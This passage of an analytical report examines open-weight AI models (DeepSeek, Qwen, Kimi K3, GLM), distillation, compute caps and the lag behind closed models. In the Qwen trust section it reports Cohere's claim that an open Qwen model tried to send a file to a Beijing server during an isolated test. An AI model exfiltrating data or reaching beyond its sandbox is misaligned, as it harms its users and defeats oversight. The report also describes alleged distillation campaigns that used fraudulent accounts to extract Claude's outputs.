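DeepSeek then shared much of this knowledge by publishing the weights and an unusually detailed account of the training, and others quickly made use of it. By the summer of 2025, Alibaba's Qwen3, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 had roughly caught up with DeepSeek on WeirdML. Baidu's switch to open release was part of the same trend, though Epoch AI is unsure whether Baidu also released its next model openly. DeepSeek also charged $2.20 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. Epoch AI attributes most of this difference to OpenAI's profit margin, an advantage that open-weight competitors ought to reduce.

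### Inventing and copying methods

In April 2026 Epoch AI asked whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute could catch up by using their compute more efficiently. They could invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods or distil the leaders' models. Any of these would have to help them more than it helps the leaders, because a method that doubles everyone's efficiency leaves the tenfold gap unchanged.

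Having less compute may encourage invention. A small developer can try an untested design, while a leader risks far more money if a giant run fails. DeepSeek devised the reinforcement-learning method described above, and also a way of compressing the data a model stores about the text it has already processed, which makes V3 cheaper to run. However, testing ideas takes compute, and some of the best ideas help most at large scale. The leaders can also outbid others for researchers. Epoch AI puts junior salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic at about twice DeepSeek's, even after allowing for the lower cost of living in China. The largest advances of recent years, including the Transformer and reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI. Epoch AI concludes that, if anything, developers with more resources have the advantage in invention.

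Copying an advance takes fewer resources because the follower knows it is possible. A small academic team came fairly close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months and with little public information. Its version scored 80.3 against the original's 90.2 on the same measure, and may have needed only half the compute. R1 is another example. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which a leader makes an advance, others work out what it did, and the gap closes until the next advance.

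Yet the leaders can copy too, most easily from developers who publish their weights and methods. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it, and the leaders would keep improving in the meantime. It is also unclear whether followers can skip the experiments. If they could, final runs should take a larger share of their research compute than at OpenAI. Denain and Wu find a larger share at MiniMax but hardly any difference at Z.ai, and MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent when its video models are excluded. Three companies are too few to settle the question.

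### Distillation

Distillation helps followers most, because the leaders have no stronger model to learn from. DeepSeek measured the effect by fine-tuning smaller models, including four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, on about 800,000 worked examples, most of them written by its own R1 model. It used no reinforcement learning on the smaller models. In the table, MATH is a set of competition problems, and compute is estimated on the assumption that Alibaba trained every size on the 18 trillion tokens it used for the largest Qwen2.5.

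| Model | Active parameters | Pretraining compute (FLOP) | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen2.5, distilled | 32 billion | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen2.5, distilled | 14 billion | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen2.5, distilled | 7 billion | 7.6 × 10²³ | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
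| Qwen2.5, distilled | 1.5 billion | 1.6 × 10²³ | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

How much compute distillation saves depends heavily on the test, and math tests alone would overstate the savings. The smallest Qwen model took about a twentieth of the pretraining compute of the largest. Its MATH score is only ten points lower, but its GPQA score is lower by almost half, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing. It beats GPT-4o on AIME by 28.9 to 9.3 but loses to it on GPQA.

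The 32-billion-parameter model used about as much pretraining compute as R1 but scored lower on all three tests. Distillation gave it most of R1's reasoning skill without R1's reinforcement learning or the research behind it, and with very little extra compute. The 800,000 examples contain about 4.3 billion tokens. Training the model on them two or three times takes about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a thousandth of its pretraining compute.

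Epoch AI looked for signs that distillation brings broader gains. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of its recipe. Human judges preferred GPT-5 to its smaller version, GPT-5-mini, only about 56 percent of the time, though the smaller version does clearly worse on some tests. Epoch AI guesses from such evidence that distillation can reduce the compute needed severalfold across a wide range of abilities, but not tenfold. It also doubts that distillation can replace large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own mistakes. It concludes that the three routes together probably do not make up for a tenfold compute disadvantage, though a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models could change that.

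### The accusations against Chinese developers

Some of DeepSeek's progress may have come from its rivals' models. The R1 paper says that DeepSeek didn't deliberately train V3's base model on synthetic text, but that some of the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Any developer who trains on recent web pages will pick up some of this model-written text.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, which it does not sell in China. DeepSeek allegedly asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade other answers, so that the grades could serve as rewards for reinforcement learning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected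 nearly half its traffic to that model within a day.

*Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that Anthropic told two American senators in June that people linked to Alibaba had held another 28.8 million exchanges in just over six weeks. Three months later, Anthropic described campaigns by seven Chinese developers. *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (ClawBeat, 2026), a second-hand summary, gives a figure of 151 million exchanges for a single Alibaba operation.

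Anthropic competes with these companies and has long argued for keeping advanced chips from China. Outsiders cannot check its logs. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, quotes an industry researcher who calls distillation a common technique and the complaint an attempt to kick away the ladder. The first point is true, and Anthropic itself calls distillation legitimate when a company uses its own models, so the dispute is about permission to distill another company's.

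DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges with Claude were only about 1 percent of the total in the February report. If each contained 10,000 tokens, a figure that Epoch AI borrows from Lambert, DeepSeek collected 1.5 billion tokens, about a third of the number it used to distil R1 into Qwen. MiniMax's alleged 13 million exchanges would come to 130 billion tokens, enough to make a real difference to a model's post-training. So DeepSeek's record is hard to explain by distillation from Claude alone, while MiniMax may have depended on it far more.

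In July 2026 Anthropic wrote that distillation could bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier, but not level with it or ahead. Epoch AI, on the other side of the argument about compute, reached a similar conclusion, although the two have different reasons for caring about it.

### DeepSeek in 2026

DeepSeek previewed its next generation, V4, in April 2026 and released the finished version of the larger model, V4-Pro, in August. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. That comes to about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times as much as V3 but a quarter as much as Llama 3.1 405B and a fiftieth as much as Grok 4. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) says the model falls slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on reasoning tests, which suggests a lag of three to six months.

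The smaller V4-Flash shows how much DeepSeek's methods had improved. With 13 billion active parameters and 32 trillion tokens, its pretraining took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than V3's. Its base model still beat the base model of V3.2, an improved V3 from December 2025, on most of DeepSeek's internal tests.

In September DeepSeek replaced it with V4.1-Flash, which has 552 billion parameters. The company reports that the new model outperforms Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, two leading Chinese open models, on several tests of coding and computer use, and Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on some (China Economic Review, *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model*, 2026). An October update completes tasks faster and with shorter outputs (Deccan Chronicle, *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner*, 2026). *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) lists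 the update among that month's open releases.

DeepSeek has also become less of an outsider. *#DeepSeek 新聞*, a news feed from the Taiwanese site 鉅亨網, reported in November that investors including the internet company Tencent had joined a second funding round. The same month, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, published evidence that the weights of six Chinese models, some of them DeepSeek's, carry traces of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips. The United States restricts the export of these chips to China. If DePue is right, DeepSeek's success is weaker evidence of what a developer can do with inferior chips.

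### What a cap would change

Under a cap near the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek would soon meet the first condition of the counterweight argument, that an outsider can train up to the limit. The compute used for its largest known run tripled in the 16 months between V3 and the V4 preview, or grew about 2.25-fold a year. At that rate, DeepSeek would reach Llama's level 1.7 years after the preview and Grok 4's after almost five. This growth is slower than the fourfold annual rate assumed earlier, and the estimate rests on two models whose size DeepSeek may have chosen for other reasons. Still, it suggests that even a very capable follower would need years to reach a cap set at the level of today's largest runs.

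Once both sides had reached the cap, the gap between them would be much smaller. Early in 2025 Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek's methods were about six months behind those of the leading American developers. If better algorithms multiply effective compute by 2.8 a year, a six-month lag is a factor of √2.8, or about 1.7. With a tenfold difference in compute as well, the follower has 17 times less effective compute. At the cap, only the factor of 1.7 would remain. Copying would also become easier, since the leaders would advance less during the months a follower needs to train its own version.

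But the six months could grow, because a limit on each model would barely restrict experiments, and Denain and Wu's figures show that most research compute goes into work other than the final runs. At the $27 million estimated earlier for a run of Llama's size, OpenAI's 2024 research compute budget would pay for about 185 such runs a year, Z.ai's for eight and MiniMax's for five. Some experiments only prepare for larger models and would become unnecessary, and developers surely learn less from the hundredth trial than from the fifth, but a difference this large would still matter.

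A rich developer could also use distillation to get around part of the limit. After pretraining V4, DeepSeek made a separate specialist for each field, such as mathematics or coding, and then trained a single model to imitate all of them. If the cap counts only the compute used on the final model, a company with many chips can train dozens of specialists and combine what they learned. A follower can do the same with fewer specialists. To prevent this, the rules would have to count the compute used on the specialists too.

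Followers that train on the outputs of the leaders' models need the leaders to keep selling access. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning, which removed the most useful material for distillation. Anthropic has tightened its checks on new accounts and is working on ways to make Claude's outputs less useful for training other models. Governments may also punish distillation. Under a cap, the leaders would have more reason to guard against distillation, and they could keep their best models for internal use or a few trusted customers. Restricting access would lose them sales, and as long as they serve the general public, some of their models' outputs will reach their rivals.

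An open-weight teacher avoids this dependence. DeepSeek could distil R1 into Qwen2.5 without asking Alibaba for access, and anyone who has downloaded R1 can use it as a teacher for as long as they like. Under a cap, one open model trained at the limit would help other developers even if they never ran it for customers. They could use its outputs to teach their own models whatever reasoning skills those outputs show, but not the newer skills that the incumbents had kept to themselves.

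## Qwen: a shared starting point for other developers

Developers can learn from an open model's outputs and can also take its weights and continue training them. For this, they most often choose Qwen, a model family from the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba. Free weights save newcomers the most expensive step but make them dependent on whoever publishes the next set.

### Sizes and licences

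Alibaba launched its chatbot Tongyi Qianwen in April 2023 and released Qwen3 two years later. VentureBeat notes that most of the models had licences that allowed commercial use. Qwen2.5, from September 2024, came in seven sizes between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. The smallest could run on a phone, while the largest needed a server. Five of the seven used the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Alibaba restricted the 3-billion-parameter model to non-commercial use, and companies with more than 100 million monthly users needed its permission to use the largest.

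Qwen's range of sizes lets developers test a method on a small model, where it takes less compute, before applying it to a larger one. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counts 66 models in the Qwen3 family alone.

### What the download figures measure

In August 2026 Alibaba announced that people had downloaded its models more than 3 billion times and made over 300,000 modified versions, or derivatives (Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*). Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, had by then recorded about 2.05 billion Qwen downloads in 2026, compared with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta, according to CCPIT, China's trade promotion council. Constellation Research reported that Hugging Face counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives, about half of Alibaba's figure but 2.6 times as many as for Meta's models. By the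 end of November the Qwen count had passed 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), a Chinese summary of Hugging Face's autumn report.

Downloads are a poor measure of use. Every request for a model's files counts as a download, including requests from automated software tests. *Economies of Open Intelligence* gives the example of vLLM, a program for running models, whose tests keep downloading an old 125-million-parameter model that hardly anyone uses. But a company that downloads a model once and serves a million customers with it adds only one download.

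The first problem especially inflates Qwen's figures because so many of its models are small. Lambert and Brand found that six Qwen3 models with 8 billion parameters or fewer had 32.9 million downloads in February 2026, about as many as all the models of OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral and three Chinese developers combined. Among models above 250 billion parameters, DeepSeek led with 47 percent of downloads. DeepSeek and the phone maker Xiaomi handled 58 percent of the open-model traffic that Lambert and Brand tracked on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models.

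Derivatives are better evidence of a shared starting point, since somebody had to choose Qwen as the base. Lambert and Brand leave out copies that only change the file format and models with five downloads or fewer. By their count, Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1 percent in January 2024 to 69 percent in February 2026. But few derivatives become products. According to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, 华尔街见闻's summary of Hugging Face's summer report, 85.6 percent of all models on the site had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. Qwen is clearly the usual choice for people who experiment with models, but how much its derivatives are used for paid work is unknown.

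### Three models built on open weights

In early 2025, a group led from Stanford University turned the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 into a reasoning model called s1, described in *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025). They collected 59,000 questions, had Google's Gemini write out its reasoning for each, and kept 1,000 examples that were difficult, varied and well written. Fine-tuning on these took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. They also made the model reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. Its score on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 26.7 to 56.7 percent, above the 44.6 percent of OpenAI's o1-preview. On the science test GPQA, it scored 59.6 percent, well below o1-preview's 73.3 percent.

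At $2 per chip-hour, the price DeepSeek assumed for V3, the fine-tuning cost about $14. Pretraining the base model at the speed Meta achieved with Llama 3.1 would have taken about 2.4 million chip-hours and cost nearly $5 million. A university group could have paid for the salaries, earlier experiments and use of Gemini that the $14 leaves out, but not for the pretraining.

Some of the improvement probably came from the base model. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained a mathematical version of Qwen2.5 by reinforcement learning with random rewards. Its score on the MATH benchmark still rose by 21 points, compared with 29 when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards did little for Llama. The training seems to have brought out habits that Qwen had picked up in pretraining, so part of the credit for cheap reasoning models belongs to Alibaba. A method tested only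 on Qwen may fail on other base models.

Singapore's SEA-LION is a family of models for Southeast Asian languages, which commercial models often handle badly. AI Singapore, a state-funded programme, began in 2023 by training models of 3 and 7 billion parameters from scratch. It later built on Llama and Google's Gemma, and in November 2025 it released a version based on Qwen3-32B, with technical help from Alibaba. The additional training used more than 100 billion tokens of text from the region, which takes about 2 × 10²² FLOP, or some $27,000 at the same prices. Alibaba had trained the base model on 36 trillion tokens, about 360 times as many.

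The Singapore government had set aside S$70 million (about US$52 million) for its language-model programme, and that money also has to pay for researchers and data. The government could have paid for a training run the size of Qwen3-32B's, at roughly $10 million, but it could hardly have afforded the research needed to make that run succeed and then a new, larger run every year.

The commercial case is Composer 2, a coding model that the American company Cursor released in March 2026 for its code editor. Cursor did not at first say which model it had built on, but users soon identified it as Kimi K2.5, an open model from China's Moonshot AI, and Cursor confirmed this. A Cursor executive said the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the compute used to train Composer 2. Kimi K2.5 has 32 billion active parameters and was pretrained on about 30 trillion tokens, which would take around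 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Cursor's share, the remaining three quarters, would then be about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and would cost at least $24 million.

Cursor could therefore have paid for pretraining. Starting from an open base model spared it the time and specialist staff that pretraining requires, and let it spend its money on coding ability, which is what it sells. The open model also gave Cursor an alternative to OpenAI and Anthropic, which supply models for its editor and sell coding agents that compete with it.

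Composer 2 also shows a problem with combining a cap and open bases. If the cap counts all the compute used to train a model, including its base, Composer 2 comes to about 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which a cap at the level of Llama 3.1 405B would allow. But if Cursor had added the same amount of training to a base already at that cap, the resulting model would have exceeded it by almost half. Nobody could then legally improve the best open bases with further training. An allowance of 1 percent for later training would be enough for s1 and SEA-LION, but far too little for Cursor. Heim and Koessler's rule of counting only pretraining would solve the problem, but leave the incumbents' later training unlimited.

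### Dependence on the next release

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared market shares. It runs from near 0, for many tiny firms, to 1 for a monopoly. Meta had 11 percent of new derivatives in February 2026, so the two largest families alone give

0.69² + 0.11² ≈ 0.49

American antitrust authorities consider a market highly concentrated when its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 0.18. By this measure, open weights have moved concentration from the sale of finished models to the supply of the base models that developers adapt. According to Hugging Face's summer report, even American organisations adapted most of the open models above 100 billion parameters that they published in the first seven months of 2026 from Chinese ones.

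This concentration does less harm than the index suggests. Alibaba cannot raise the price of weights that people have already downloaded, or take them back. Developers can also switch to another supplier's model, as AI Singapore has done several times. The United Arab Emirates built its reasoning model K2-Think on Qwen2.5 in September 2025, then used a base model trained in the UAE for the second version a few months later. Switching means repeating the added training and the tests, which costs little for a project like s1 and a lot for Cursor. Alibaba's main power is to decide what it publishes next, and in 2026 it has released some weights and withheld others.

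| Model | Release in 2026 | Parameters (active) | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | February | 397 billion (17 billion) | Open, Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | Spring | Not published | Closed |
| Qwen3.8-Max | August | 2.4 trillion (95 billion) | Open, with commercial limits |
| Qwen3.8-27B | August | 27 billion | Open, Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen4-Max | November | 2.4 trillion (not published) | Closed |
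| Qwen4-35B-A3B | December | 35 billion (3 billion) | Open, Apache 2.0 |

In the spring, the newsletter AI Central described three closed releases within three days as part of a retreat from open weights, while Alibaba promised to keep publishing models in "developer-friendly sizes". In August, Alibaba went further and published Qwen3.8-Max, its first open model from its top tier (凤凰网's *阿里正式开放Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B模型权重* (2026)). The open version handles only text, while the original also accepts images (*Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*). Its licence also requires businesses above a $50 million threshold to negotiate with Alibaba or use its cloud service. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* interprets the unrestricted smaller model as a way to win customers who will later have to pay for the large one.

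Three months later, in November, Alibaba released the successor, Qwen4-Max, without open weights. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, contrasts this with earlier Qwen flagships, but Qwen3.8-Max is the only top-tier model Alibaba has ever opened, so keeping Qwen4-Max closed was a return to its usual practice. Alibaba had also removed training data that would improve the model's skill at cyberattacks. Сизов (2026), in *Alibaba представляє нову флагманську модель штучного інтелекту*, links the new safeguards to incidents that had raised concern about open-weight models. Smaller versions followed, as promised, beginning on 4 December with Qwen4-35B-A3B, which anyone may use commercially (钛媒体's *千问大模型正式开源Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026)). Alibaba now seems to follow Meta's policy of publishing models that attract developers and selling access to the best one.

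Governments that build on Qwen have no say in whether Alibaba keeps releasing open-weight versions. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* finds one national project using Qwen before 2025 and a new one in each quarter of that year, two in Thailand and one each in the United Arab Emirates and Uganda. A change of policy at Alibaba, or Chinese export controls on weights, could leave all of these projects without a successor to the model they use.

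The worry in Europe is more general. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, warns in its *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* that adopting Chinese open models uncritically "simply substitutes one dependency for another". The European Union has 5 to 6 percent of the world's AI compute, against about 75 percent in the United States. Weights also come without the engineers, safety tools and hosting that an organisation needs to use them. CFG wants governments to direct some of their roughly €2 trillion in yearly purchases to European open-weight developers. But it estimates that Mistral, the leading one, is 6 to 12 months behind the best American and Chinese systems, and it advises against relying on any single company.

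Qwen also raises a question of trust. According to Stan, the Canadian developer Cohere said in October that an open Qwen model had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a test in an isolated environment. Users who run the model on their own machines can block such a connection, but only if they suspect the model might attempt one.

Still, the two dependencies are unequal. In the summer of 2026 the United States briefly banned overseas access to Anthropic's Fable 5, and foreign customers could do nothing about it. If Alibaba stopped publishing new models, a European hospital running Qwen could keep running the model it has, but over the following years it would fall behind hospitals that moved on to better ones.

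### An old model under a fixed cap

Published weights fall behind more slowly under a fixed cap. At the growth rates used earlier, after three years without a cap, the leaders would have about 2,700 times the effective compute of a model published today. Under a fixed cap, they would have only about 22 times that of a published model trained up to the cap. That gap is still large, but builders could close part of it by applying newer post-training to the old base, if the rules allowed it. They would need a new base to benefit from improvements in pretraining.

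Under a cap, though, more organisations could eventually make that new base. At the chip prices used for s1 and SEA-LION, a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B's would cost about $53 million, twice the earlier estimate, which was based on an optimistic rental price. That is roughly all of Singapore's S$70 million, but the cost would fall as chips improve. Without a cap, a country trying to keep up with the leaders would have to pay for about five times as much compute every year, which is why so many countries wait for Alibaba or Meta to release models.

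Qwen's own progress suggests how much methods alone can do. Qwen4-Max has as many parameters as Qwen3.8-Max, yet the average cost of a task on Alibaba's internal office-work test fell from $4.43 to $1.67. Some of the saving came from Alibaba cutting its price for input text from $2 to $1.50 per million tokens, and most of the rest came from using fewer tokens. Alibaba may have trained the new model for longer, in which case a compute cap would have prevented part of the gain. But anyone who held the weights of Qwen3.8-Max was noticeably behind within three months.

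Lambert observes that many organisations install an open model once, find it good enough and never replace it. The supplier's next decision hardly matters to them, with or without a cap. It matters most to companies like Cursor, whose products compete with the newest closed models.

If training compute were capped at the level used for Llama 3.1 405B, developers would already have a strong open model to build on. Qwen3.8-Max would have reached that cap at about 67 trillion training tokens. If Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion, as it did Qwen3, it used a little over half the compute allowed. In that case, newcomers could start from that point, with better methods than Meta had in 2024. Larger businesses would still need Alibaba's permission to use the model, and the cap would keep them dependent on its licence for longer because a better free model would take longer to arrive.

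## Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3: open models close to the best closed ones

Until the summer of 2026, there was little evidence of how customers and competitors respond when a free model is nearly as good as those on sale, because hardly anyone used DeepSeek's R1 for paid work. There is now some evidence from Kimi K3, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released that July, and GLM-5.3, from its rival Z.ai. A compute cap combined with open release would produce a similar market, so these models are the closest existing test of the argument that open models can be a counterweight to incumbents.

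### What the two models matched

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) introduces a mixture-of-experts model with 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any open model before it. Each token uses 16 of 896 experts, so about 104 billion parameters are active at a time. Moonshot says that a new design and better data make K3 use compute about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2. If K3 was trained on about as much text as K2.5, 30 trillion tokens, pretraining took about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is half as much as Llama 3.1 405B took, so a cap at Llama's level would have allowed it.

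Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, compares the model with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which Moonshot considered the strongest closed models at the time. The table shows some of the scores, along with those of Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA) | 93.5 | 92.6 | 94.1 | 91.2 |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 88.3 | 88.0 | 88.8 | 82.7 |
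| Very long coding tasks (SWE-Marathon) | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 | 13.0 |
| Software engineering (DeepSWE) | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 | 46.2 |
| Questions about office documents (OfficeQA Pro) | 63.3 | 69.9 | 63.2 | 41.4 |
| Operating a computer (OSWorld 2.0) | 58.3 | 66.1 | 62.6 | – |
| Research physics (CritPt) | 23.4 | 28.6 | 32.3 | 20.9 |

The card gives scores for both K3 and Fable 5 on 33 non-vision tests, and K3 was ahead on 13. Moonshot ran many of the tests itself, and it notes that Fable 5 used a fallback on 35 percent of the SWE-Marathon tasks, which may have lowered Fable 5's score. But Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, ranked K3 fourth in the world, with 57.1 on its Intelligence Index, which combines about ten tests.

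In June, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters, about a quarter as many as K3. It had released GLM-5.3 by August. Cloutier and colleagues judged that K3 and GLM-5.3, unlike R1, could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic rich.

Cloutier and colleagues kept using Fable 5 for their daily work even though K3 beat it on their own combined score. Moonshot admits to a "noticeable gap in user experience" and warns that K3 may make unexpected decisions when instructions are ambiguous.

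American officials have accused Moonshot of using Fable's outputs to build K3 and of acquiring Nvidia chips illegally. Reuters' *Exclusive-China's Moonshot in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing* (2026) reports that Moonshot attributes K3's performance to its new architecture. According to Cloutier and colleagues' dates, Fable 5 had been on sale for only about five weeks when K3 appeared, which is long enough for its outputs to influence the last stages of training, but hardly the pretraining.

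### Kimi K3.1 Pro, Mistral Large 4 and Ergo

In October Moonshot improved K3 without pretraining a new base model. 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, explains that Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by giving K3 a large additional round of reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields and changing some of the layers that handle long texts. K3.1 Pro scored 67 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a newer set of command-line tasks, up from 13 percent for K3 and about level with Anthropic's Opus 5.5, according to Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. On a set of scientific computing tasks, however, Moonshot itself reported 38.1 for K3.1 Pro, 63.3 for Opus 5.5 and 68.1 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

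K3.1 Pro came fourth on the Artificial Analysis index, as K3 had in July. It did worse on Agent Arena, which ranks AI agents on real work. Agent Arena records when users confirm that a task is done, when they complain or correct the agent, and when the agent's commands fail. It uses these signals to estimate how much better or worse than average each model does. In more than 17,500 sessions, K3.1 Pro did 5.1 percent better than average, up from 0.9 percent for K3. That made it the best open model but only 13th overall.

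Moonshot published the weights in early November (TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026)). It had first cut data about hacking from the training, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

Western companies also released large open models. In late October the French developer Mistral published the weights of Large 4, which has a trillion parameters. On 1 December Amazon released Ergo as an American alternative to the Chinese models. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that Ergo passed 65 percent of the tasks on Amazon's coding test, while Opus 5.5 passed 85 percent at ten times the cost. Amazon is betting that many customers will accept a weaker model for a tenth of the cost.

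### Why estimates of the lag differ

The lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and the first open-weight model reaching it. Estimates range from three to ten months.

| Measure | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, average on the Epoch Capabilities Index | To October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, average on the same index | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues, reasoning models | September 2024 to May 2025 | 8.5 months |
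| Cloutier and colleagues, agents | November 2025 to April 2026 | 4.8 months |
| Nine public benchmarks | First half of 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | First half of 2026 | 8 to 10 months |

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score, on a scale that sets GPT-5 at 150. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about seven points on average. It later reported that the gap had grown to eight points by May 2026, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

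Kimi K2.6 shows how such an estimate works. It scored 151.6 when Moonshot released it on 20 April 2026. GPT-5, from August 2025, had scored just below that, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November, had scored 153.5, so K2.6 was about five months behind. But Epoch AI's confidence interval for K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. K2.6 would be more than eight months behind at the bottom of that range and ahead of every closed model then on sale near the top. An average over several models is more reliable than a single estimate, but a change from three months to four is too small to establish a trend.

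Cloutier and colleagues measured how long an open model takes to catch up with the first closed model of a new kind. They chose four benchmarks typical of each period, set the best result on each to 100 and averaged the scores. For reasoning, they measured the time from OpenAI's o1-preview to DeepSeek's improved R1, and for agents, from Anthropic's Opus 4.5 to K2.6. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each generation.

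This conclusion depends heavily on which closed model is the starting point. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did better than Opus 4.5 on the agent tests, and GLM-5.2 matched it six months later. Measured from GPT-5.2, the catch-up time fell by less than a third. By the time K2.6 matched Opus 4.5, Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

The lag is longest on private benchmarks, whose questions the testers keep secret. Developers can prepare for public benchmarks by training on similar tasks, and Chinese developers have an incentive to do so because they want to appear close behind the leaders. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, thinks they focus on benchmarks slightly more than the leaders do but considers their models strong. Part of the difference may also come from how the tests are run. To protect private questions, testers often avoid the Chinese developer's own service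 and use another host, which may run the model slightly less well. On both kinds of benchmark, the lag was shortest when R1 appeared and has grown since, which contradicts the idea that it keeps halving.

All these figures describe gaps that open models have already closed. How long they will need to match today's closed leaders is unknown.

Open models trail the best closed ones by much less in capability than in compute. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 on the ECI in January 2026, slightly above the 147.4 of xAI's Grok 4 from six months earlier. By Epoch AI's estimates, Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train K2.5, and xAI used 86 times as much for Grok 4. The compute estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, and xAI may have used its compute poorly. Even so, a cap far below the largest past training runs could permit models as capable as those runs produced.

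### The lead outsiders cannot see

Release dates understate the incumbents' lead, because a developer can use a model internally before selling it. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before its release. They assume that Anthropic finished training Mythos, its most powerful model, in mid-February 2026, which would mean a delay of 114 days before the release of Fable. Open developers also take some time to publish, so the true lag is

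true lag = public lag + closed developer's delay − open developer's delay

Adding the closed model's 3.7-month delay to Epoch AI's four-month lag, and subtracting an assumed one-month delay for the open model, gives a true lag of 6.7 months. Anyone who wants to run the open model independently also has to wait for the weights. Moonshot published K3's weights eleven days after it began selling access.

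If a cap applied to training and not just to sale, an unreleased model could not be larger than a released one, and the hidden lead would come only from better methods. At the growth rates used earlier, 14-fold a year without a cap and 2.8-fold with one, keeping a model secret for 3.7 months would give a 2.3-fold lead in effective compute without a cap and about a 1.4-fold lead with one. The incumbents' researchers would still benefit from using the unreleased model in their own work. Inspectors would also have to find training runs that the developer had never announced.

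### Why most users rent a free model

The K3 download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison 2026). It is that small only because Moonshot trained the model to work with 4-bit numbers. At the usual 16 bits, the parameters would fill 5.6 terabytes. Even at 4 bits, holding them takes three servers with eight H100s each, not counting the memory needed for users' text. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips with fast connections between them.

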